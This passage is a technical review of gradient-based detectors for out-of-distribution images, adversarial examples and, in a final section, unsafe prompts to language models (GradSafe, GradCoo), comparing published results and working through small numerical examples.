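| g rescaled to the sign step's ℓ2 length | ε·√D·‖g‖₂ | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| η·g | η·‖g‖₂² | 0.046 | 0.025 |

The sign step raises the score equally for gradients with the same ℓ1 norm, while both raw steps raise it more when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels than when it is spread evenly. If every image's gradient made the same angle with its sign map, the first two steps would produce the same ranking once ε was adjusted, so replacing the sign would not affect detection to first order. Replacing it can matter only if familiar and unfamiliar images differ in how evenly their gradients are spread.

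A fair experiment would use the same network, images, temperature and predicted class for each version, and would choose each step size from the same number of candidates on the same validation images. The rescaled raw step should have the same ℓ2 length for every image, as the sign step does when no pixel has zero gradient. Otherwise the experiment would mix the effects of direction and length, as some of the transfer comparisons did.

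The comparison should also include a version that leaves the image unchanged and adds ε·‖∇ log S‖₁ to its log score. If this worked equally well, moving the image would only be an indirect way of measuring the gradient's size, and a detector could skip the second run of the network.

### The same step with a distance score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, kept the sign step but replaced the probability with a distance. They meant their score to detect deliberately altered images as well as unfamiliar ones. For each class c, they compute the average μ_c of the network's internal features f(x) over the training images. They also estimate one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance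 to the nearest class:

M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. The detector then moves the image by ε·sign(∇M), which brings its features closer to the nearest class, and recomputes the score. It repeats this at several layers and combines the scores with weights learned from validation images.

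The first-order rise is ε·‖∇M‖₁, but here a larger rise doesn't necessarily indicate a familiar image. Suppose a single feature with variance 1 lies at a distance d from the class average, so that M = −d². If k is the ℓ1 norm of the feature's gradient with respect to the input, the step shortens d by about εk and raises M by about 2dεk. When k is the same for all images, distant ones therefore gain more, but their order stays the same. The step improves the ranking only if familiar images have a larger k. For example, a familiar image at a distance of 3.2 might move 1.0 closer, to 2.2, while an unfamiliar one at 3.0 moves only 0.5, to 2.5.

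Lee and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Several layers | Sign step | False acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 67.53% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | No | Yes | 13.45% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | No | No | 45.49% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis | No | Yes | 7.74% | 0.983 |
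| Mahalanobis | Yes | No | 8.55% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | 3.58% | 0.991 |

The sign step alone removed 83% of the single-layer detector's errors, a much larger share than it contributed to ODIN's improvement on CIFAR-10. Combining layers helped about as much, and adding the step then removed more than half of the remaining errors. These results come from one pair of datasets, and the researchers tuned the settings on images from both.

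Lee and colleagues then tuned both methods on adversarial examples instead of unfamiliar images. For SVHN images on one CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN's false-acceptance rate rose from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than the baseline's 79.7%, and the Mahalanobis detector's rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. They say their Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial examples outperforms even ODIN tuned on real unfamiliar images. Its false-acceptance rate is lower in 15 of their 18 comparisons, and SVHN was the unfamiliar dataset in the three exceptions.

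The two detectors can also fail on different kinds of change. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, trained a network to classify gender from the faces of 26-year-olds and gradually lowered the age of the test faces. ODIN detected the change but the Mahalanobis detector did not. The Mahalanobis detector succeeded on book reviews written after the training year, while ODIN's AUROC fell below 0.5. Both detected changes in the brightness of hand X-rays.

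Park and colleagues attribute this to where the changed inputs lie in the network's feature space. Younger faces moved into the space between the two classes, where confidence is low but the nearest class is always close. Later reviews moved away from both the training data and the decision boundary, so the network became more confident about them. A sign step can correct small errors in such rankings, but it evidently cannot correct a score that moves the wrong way as inputs become less familiar.

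### GradNorm and the objection to gradients

A detector can also use the size of a gradient directly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which averages the loss over every possible label and takes the gradient of that average with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, rather than the input. The score is the ℓ1 norm of this gradient, and familiar images should score higher than unfamiliar ones. The method has no step size or temperature to tune.

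When the loss covers all the labels equally, a confident prediction is far from the uniform target and produces a large gradient. Using only the predicted label reverses the pattern. Training has already made that label's loss small on familiar images, so their gradients are small too.

GradNorm's average false-acceptance rate was 54.7% on an ImageNet network and four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 73.0% for ODIN. But Huang and colleagues ran ODIN without its sign step in this test because they found that the step gave no further improvement on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the baseline (81.7% against 77.0%). Huang and colleagues suggest that its class-by-class estimates become less workable with 1,000 classes.

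They also tried other norms in place of the ℓ1 norm. The average false-acceptance rate was 76.8% with the ℓ2 norm, 83.6% with the max norm, and between 55.8% and 56.6% for p from 0.3 to 0.8. They suggest that the ℓ1 norm works well because higher norms give too much weight to the largest entries. That would favour the sign step in ODIN, which also measures an ℓ1 norm. However, the gradients here are with respect to the weights, not the input, and the ranking of the norms varies by dataset. For photographs of textures, the rate was 33.4% with p = 0.8 and 61.4% with the ℓ1 norm.

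#### A product that needs no backpropagation

The last layer's gradient has a simple form. If h is the list of features entering that layer and there are C classes, GradNorm's score at T = 1 is

‖h‖₁ · Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|.

With features (2, 0, 1) and probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the product is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The first factor measures how strongly the features respond, and the second measures how far the prediction is from giving every class equal probability. Both are available after an ordinary forward pass. Huang and colleagues derived this product themselves and saw it as a strength because it combines information from the features and the output.

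Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that GradNorm works because it combines those two quantities, and that the gradient itself contributes nothing. In tests on six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906, while the second factor alone reached 0.935. The features did matter on ImageNet, where multiplying ‖h‖₁ by the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits) raised the average AUROC from GradNorm's 0.864 to 0.879 and improved detection on all four unfamiliar datasets. Changing the norm of h to p = 0.3 raised the average to 0.917, though they acknowledge choosing this value on the test data.

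They also tested the idea that a large gradient shows how much the network would have to change its features to learn an unfamiliar image. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more useful than those from the last layer. But the score they designed to capture such changes had an AUROC of 0.787 with the whole network's gradients and 0.925 with the last layer's.

The objection is decisive for GradNorm, because exactly the same score can be computed without gradients. It doesn't carry over directly to ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector, because an input gradient depends on the weights and active units of every layer, so h and the class probabilities do not determine it. Igoe and colleagues did not test the input step. That step clearly helped on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

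### GAIA and the later comparisons

*GAIA* (2023) uses the same kind of gradients that researchers use for explanations, because a network's explanation of an unfamiliar image should look abnormal. It takes the derivatives of class scores with respect to the values in the network's internal feature maps. It has two versions.

GAIA-Z computes the share of derivatives in each channel that are not exactly zero, then combines the shares across channels and layers by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Unfamiliar images have far fewer zeros and so get higher scores. GAIA-Z uses less of the gradient than a sign map does, because it discards the sign of each derivative as well as its size. GAIA-A averages the raw derivatives in each channel, so positive and negative values can cancel, and takes the absolute value of the average. It then divides by the square root of a similar average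 at the last feature map. For a channel with derivatives (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0), GAIA-Z computes 0.5, and GAIA-A computes 0.05 before the division.

The table gives average false-acceptance rates from *GAIA*'s experiments. ASH is a competing method that uses the network's features and no gradients.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-40 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
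| Baseline | 50.6% | 46.3% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| ODIN | 41.1% | 37.1% | 82.6% | 73.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 29.0% | 41.0% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm | 64.3% | 74.9% | 86.3% | 54.7% |
| ASH | 26.4% | 40.0% | 80.7% | 32.2% |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3% | 18.0% | 29.1% | 52.9% |
| GAIA-A | 12.7% | 18.8% | 69.0% | 37.4% |

In a 2023 comparison, ODIN was well behind the best methods on ImageNet and barely better than the baseline on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, but it beat every earlier method on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. Its ImageNet figure is identical to the one from Huang and colleagues' test, so it was probably also obtained without the sign step. These results are three years old and cover only convolutional networks, so they don't establish where ODIN ranks today.

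The rankings also depend heavily on the network. GradNorm did worse than the baseline on both CIFAR-10 networks here. But in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which used a smaller ResNet-20 and a somewhat different set of unfamiliar images, GradNorm's average rate was 28.4%, compared with 39.1% for ODIN.

GAIA-Z's results on CIFAR show that a detector can work very well without using the size of the gradient. GAIA-Z beats GradNorm, but a score that needs no gradients might do equally well, so Igoe and colleagues' objection remains. The number of zero derivatives may largely reflect which ReLU units are inactive, and a forward pass is enough to identify those units. Comparing GAIA-Z with a simple count of active units would test this. The dependence on exact zeros could also limit the method, since networks with smooth activation functions rarely produce them. *GAIA* reports poorer performance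 on vision transformers, but explains this by the difficulty of applying existing attribution methods to them.

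## Detecting adversarial inputs from their gradient maps

A logistic regression with two classes is simple enough to work out by hand what an input gradient reveals about an altered image. The model gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where w is its list of weights. A detector doesn't know the true label, so it uses the loss for the label the model predicts. If c is the model's confidence in that label, the gradient is

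g = −(1 − c)·w for class 1, and g = (1 − c)·w for class 0.

The table uses the running example's numbers as the weights, w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02), for three images that the model assigns to class 1.

| Confidence | 1 − c | Gradient | Sign map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | (−0.24, 0.12, −0.032, −0.008) | (−1, +1, −1, −1) |
| 99% | 0.01 | (−0.006, 0.003, −0.0008, −0.0002) | (−1, +1, −1, −1) |
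| 99.9% | 0.001 | (−0.0006, 0.0003, −0.00008, −0.00002) | (−1, +1, −1, −1) |

Every image in class 1 has the same sign map, altered or not, so the signs alone can't be used to detect altered images. The gradient's size varies with the model's confidence. An image altered just enough to change the prediction ends up near the decision boundary, where confidence is low and the gradient is large. But an altered image at 99.9% confidence has a smaller gradient than a clean one at 99%. In this model, the gradient's size also adds no information beyond the confidence, which an ordinary forward pass already gives.

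### Why signs vary in larger models

Sign maps start to differ between images as soon as there is a third class. In a linear model with several classes, the loss gradient for the predicted class k is

g = Σ_{j≠k} p_j·(w_j − w_k).

Suppose the model predicts "dog", and one pixel has a weight of 0 for dog, +1 for cat and −1 for truck. The derivative at that pixel is p_cat − p_truck, so its sign shows whether cat or truck is more probable. A cat photograph altered to pass as a dog may still have "cat" as its second most probable class. Many real dog photographs do too, but across thousands of pixels and many classes, the signs could differ enough to help detect altered images.

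Hidden layers add a second source of variation because the derivatives depend on which units are active. In the earlier contrast network, the derivative for the strokes is +1 for a light digit and −1 for a dark one. Sign maps in a deep network can therefore carry information about how the network processed an image, although the signs of small derivatives flip easily. Experiments are needed to determine whether sign maps differ between clean and altered images.

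### Detectors that use the gradient's size

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested a simple detection rule on a CIFAR-10 network. The rule flags an image if the norm of the gradient of the network's output is above 2.45, a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms. It flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of images altered by PGD, and every image altered by the Boundary or Carlini-Wagner attack.

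A false-alarm rate of 6% is a serious limitation when altered images are rare. If 100 images in 100,000 were altered by PGD, the rule would catch 96 of them and raise about 5,990 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The experiment also perturbed each image only until the network misclassified it. Such images tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the gradient is large in the logistic model.

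Other detectors use gradients with respect to the weights. *GraN* (2020) takes the norm of this gradient in each layer, on the premise that misclassified images have larger gradients than correctly classified ones. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) also compare an image's gradient with those of training images, and report an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 against a range of attacks. They found that altered images usually had larger gradients than clean ones, but smaller ones for one iterative attack. In the logistic model, altered images also have smaller gradients than clean ones if an attack ends at very high confidence in the wrong class.

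#### AdvCheck

In *AdvCheck*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) compute what they call the local gradient, the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to the outputs of a hidden layer. The layer is usually the one between the convolutional and fully connected parts of the network. They add random noise to clean images until the network misclassifies them, then train a small classifier to distinguish the local gradients of the clean images from those of the noisy ones. Training each detector requires only 10 to 15 clean images and 200 to 300 noisy ones, with no adversarial examples.

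Chen and colleagues tested the method on six networks trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or ImageNet. It detected between 92.9% and 100% of the images altered by each of eight attacks, and wrongly flagged 0% to 5% of benign images. They made the altered images from training images. If the benign images also came from the training set, false alarms could be more common on new images.

The detector receives raw gradient values, which include both sign and size. Chen and colleagues attribute its success to size, because the local gradients of altered images were up to a thousand times as large as those of benign ones.

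Their definition refers to scores before the softmax, which is hard to reconcile with some of the results. In the standard versions of ResNet20 and MobileNetV1, two of the six networks, a single linear layer follows the chosen hidden layer. The derivative of a logit with respect to that hidden layer's outputs therefore equals the class's weights, which are the same for every image the network assigns to that class. The derivative of the probability does vary, and with two classes it is proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the network's confidence. This product is 0.24 at 60% confidence and 0.0001 at 99.99%, a ratio of 2,400.

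If the experiments differentiated probabilities, AdvCheck may largely be measuring confidence, as the gradient's size does in the logistic model. Several of the attacks and the process that adds noise for training stop once the class changes, so many of the images probably had low confidence. Chen and colleagues tested five rival detectors but not a simple confidence threshold, which would be a useful comparison.

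AdvCheck also flagged up to 97% of images that the network misclassified without an attack, including some with simulated bad weather. It therefore seems to detect likely errors in general. A user may want that, but it makes an alarm weak evidence that someone tampered with the image.

### Saliency maps as input to a second classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) alter a set of images, compute a raw gradient map for every clean and altered image, and stack each map on its image as extra channels. They then train a second network to classify the stacks as clean or altered, letting it learn which features of the map matter.

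The table gives the range over four attacks, each with its own detector. The false-alarm rates follow from the detectors' accuracy on clean images.

| Data | False alarms | Altered images detected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2–9% | 91–98% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 7–11% | 84–94% |

These results don't establish how much the gradient map contributes, because the detector also sees the altered image. Zhang and colleagues first built a simpler detector that used only the feature maps from the network's first layer, and it caught 99.0% of altered images. (They report a false-positive rate of 99.1%, presumably a misprint for the share of clean images it accepted.) They added the saliency map because they expected it to make the detector harder to mislead. They give no results for the map alone, or for a map reduced to signs or absolute values.

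### Maps that look the same for clean and altered images

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) altered ImageNet photographs with three attacks and computed saliency maps for the class that a VGG16 network predicted. With every existing method they tried, the maps of the clean and altered versions looked the same. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who state that the map of an altered image always looks different from that of a clean one.

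A detector can distinguish gradient maps that look alike to a viewer, partly because programs rescale maps for display. In the logistic model, the maps at 60% and 99% confidence look identical after rescaling, although one gradient is 40 times the other. A detector that uses the gradient's size can easily tell them apart. A trained classifier can also combine thousands of differences too small for a viewer to notice, and Zhang and colleagues' detector also receives the altered pixels.

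Gu and Tresp measured a similar effect in guided backpropagation, a method that passes only positive gradients back through each active ReLU. They compared the maps for two classes of object in each of several photographs that contained more than one class. When they reduced each map to two values, according to whether a pixel's entry was positive, the two maps matched at nearly every pixel. The average size of the entries before rescaling differed by 0% to 80%. In this test, the sign-like pattern hardly distinguished the classes, but the sizes did. However, they compared classes within one image, not clean and altered images, and guided backpropagation is not the plain gradient.

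To bring out the differences, Gu and Tresp divide each class's map by its total in each colour channel, subtract the map for a rival class and keep the positive part. For example, maps of (6, 3, 1) and (3, 6, 1) give (0.3, −0.3, 0) after division and subtraction, so only the first pixel is kept. In one of their examples, the resulting map highlights a sheepdog's head in the clean photograph, but the background and parts of the body in the altered ones. Dividing by the total removes the map's overall size, so the difference between the clean and altered photographs must come from the relative sizes of the entries.

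### Comparing the directions of small steps

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, base their detector on how the network responds to a sign step. The detector works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the image with random changes to at most three pixels. Also find the most similar clean image of the predicted class in a reference collection.
2. For each of the four most probable classes, compute the loss gradient on each of the three images and take a sign step of 0.0013.
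3. Record how each step changes the network's features in its last two layers.
4. Measure the angles between these changes for each pair of images, and pass the results to a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on clean and altered images.

The three directions tend to agree on clean images and differ on altered ones. The step is tiny, almost the same size as ODIN's usual step.

Signs determine how the image moves, but the detector never compares sign maps. To first order, the change in the features is

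Δf ≈ ε·J·sign(g),

where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign removes the size of the loss gradient from the step, and measuring only the angle removes the length of the response. The relative sizes of the derivatives in J still affect the angle. In the logistic model the only feature is the score w·x. A step that raises the loss for a given class always moves that score the same way, so the angle would be zero for every pair and the detector would learn nothing.

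The experiments used five attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. The average AUROC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. Using several classes improved detection, particularly on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC for single-step sign attacks rose from 0.941 with one class to 0.998 with four. This fits the earlier point that gradients contain information about rival classes.

Wu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate at any threshold. They also did not try the raw gradient in step 2, so the effect of taking the sign is unknown. Scores against fixed attacks overstate performance against an informed adversary, for which Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64.

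### Whether sign-step tests favour some detectors

Many of these tests use attacks built from sign steps, including PGD and the single sign step. A single sign step adds a faint copy of a sign map to the image. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient for the original label keeps the same signs after the step, and with two classes, the gradient for the new label has the opposite signs. A detector that receives both the image and its gradient map could learn to recognise this match, which might be absent from images altered in other ways.

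Zhang and colleagues observed that on MNIST, the saliency map of an altered digit looked similar to the change made to the digit. They did not see this resemblance on ImageNet. Their detectors were also sensitive to the size of the sign-of-gradient step used to alter an image. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest of four step sizes was 100% accurate at that size but only 58% accurate at the smallest. One trained on the smallest was 89% to 91% accurate at all four. Detectors trained on single sign-of-gradient steps also transferred poorly to an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, as did detectors trained on that attack to single steps.

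Wu and colleagues' results allow a more direct check. They trained one version of their detector on each attack and another only on images altered by a single sign step. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the four networks.

| Attack in the test | Uses sign steps | Trained on the same attack | Trained on single sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Boundary (uses only the predicted labels) | No | 0.985 | 0.969 |
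| ADef (deforms the image) | No | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Carlini-Wagner (optimises the change) | No | 0.963 | 0.936 |

Training on sign steps did not lower the detector's score against PGD, but lowered it by about 0.02 on average against the other three attacks. The largest drop, from 0.910 to 0.837, was for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a DenseNet. The detector therefore learned something specific to sign steps, but most of what it learned also worked against the other attacks. PGD resembles a single sign step in other ways, such as changing nearly every pixel, so the signs may not be the reason the score fell only for the other attacks.

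Detectors based on gradient size show no such preference. The 2018 threshold rule caught more images from the Boundary and Carlini-Wagner attacks than from PGD, and AdvCheck learned from random noise. A cleaner test, which nobody appears to have published, would alter the same images once with sign steps and once with raw-gradient steps of equal length, then compare how often each detector flags the two versions.

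### Alarms based on explanations

Some detectors use an explanation to modify the image or the network, and flag the input if the prediction changes. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) blends a Grad-CAM map into the image, which should reinforce a correct prediction and disturb a wrong one. Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their average gradients and keeps only the positive part of the sum, so the map depends on the sizes of the gradients.

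The table gives their ImageNet results for images altered by a sign step. A false alarm here means blending changed the label of a clean image.

| Weight of the map | VGG16: false alarms | VGG16: detected | ResNet50: false alarms | ResNet50: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 18.4% | 14.8% | 22.2% |
| 0.3 | 21.8% | 53.5% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.3% | 83.3% |

On the ResNet50, the detector flags clean images almost as often as altered ones. Ye and colleagues improved the results by also swapping the red and blue channels, but the improvement came from the swap, not the saliency map. On the VGG16, swapping the channels alone detected 70.7% of sign-step images with 5.2% false alarms, while adding the map at a weight of 0.1 detected 69.5% with 5.7%. The map was more useful when they subtracted the average colour instead of swapping channels, raising detection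 of Carlini-Wagner images from 63.8% to 69.6% with no extra false alarms.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined another explanation-based detector, Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI, 2018), and found a more serious problem with false alarms. AmI finds the units in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as the eyes and nose. It strengthens those units, weakens the others and raises an alarm if the network then names a different person. Ma and Ye point out that the original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not reveal false alarms.

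In a replication attempt, matching the published detection rates required a different strengthening parameter for nearly every attack. With the default value of 60, the detection rate for one type of attack was 19% instead of the published 97%. The results also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

Lowering the parameter to 5 caught three adversarial examples that the default had missed. But among images that the original network still identified correctly, it raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% (10 of 4,251) to 92% (4,948 of 5,385). These images came from attacks that had failed to change the prediction, so the rate on untouched photographs may differ.

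*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses no gradient map. It relies partly on small networks, trained only on clean images, that reconstruct a classifier's earlier features from its final ones. The detector treats large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. The idea is still related to the size of derivatives because it depends on how strongly each layer amplifies a small change. In 88% of attacked images, at least one layer amplified the change beyond a limit set from harmless transformations, compared with 4% of harmlessly transformed images.

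Yun and colleagues also choose the false-alarm rate in advance. They score a separate set of clean images and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of clean images should score above it. With 999 clean images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. The same procedure would work for detectors based on gradient signs or sizes, and would make their false-alarm rates comparable.

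### Screening prompts to language models

Gradients can also help flag prompts that ask a language model for something harmful, which need not be adversarial examples in the sense used for images. An earlier method, GradSafe, pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Unsafe prompts tend to have gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe computes the cosine similarity between a new prompt's gradient and those of known unsafe prompts.

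The cosine keeps the signs, which Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, consider a weakness. Two gradients of (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) involve the same weights equally strongly, but their cosine is −1. Their method, GradCoo, divides the gradients in each part of the model by their standard deviation and takes absolute values. It then computes the dot product s_u with an unsafe reference gradient and s_s with a safe one. The score for that part of the model is

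s = s_u / (s_u + s_s),

and the prompt's score is the average over all the parts.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.44 for random guessing on this set.

| Version | Signs | Rescaled | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCoo | Dropped | Yes | 0.955 |
| GradCoo without absolute values | Kept | Yes | 0.575 |
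| GradCoo without rescaling | Dropped | No | 0.571 |
| GradCoo without either | Kept | No | 0.585 |
| GradSafe | Kept | By the cosine | 0.936 |

At its chosen threshold, GradCoo had a precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.925, which means it wrongly flagged about 23 of the 250 safe prompts, or 9%. On a second dataset, ToxicChat, its area under the curve was 0.789, compared with 0.755 for GradSafe.

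The formula itself probably causes much of the drop from 0.955 to 0.575, so the drop is weaker evidence against keeping signs than its size suggests. With absolute values, both dot products are positive and s lies between 0 and 1, but when signs are kept, a dot product can be negative and the denominator can pass through zero. If s_u is 0.3 and s_s is −0.2, the score is 3. If s_s is −0.4 instead, the score is −3, although the prompts are almost equally similar to the unsafe reference. GradSafe, which keeps the signs in a formula that suits them, comes within 0.019 of GradCoo.

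Of the experiments on these detectors, Yang and colleagues' comes closest to comparing signs with sizes, but it tests only the removal of signs. Keeping the signs and replacing every size with 1 would complete the comparison, using a score that allows negative values, such as the cosine. The result would still concern gradients with respect to weights, whose signs depend on the input differently from those of input gradients. In the logistic model, the weight gradient is a multiple of the input x, while the input gradient is a multiple of the fixed weights w.
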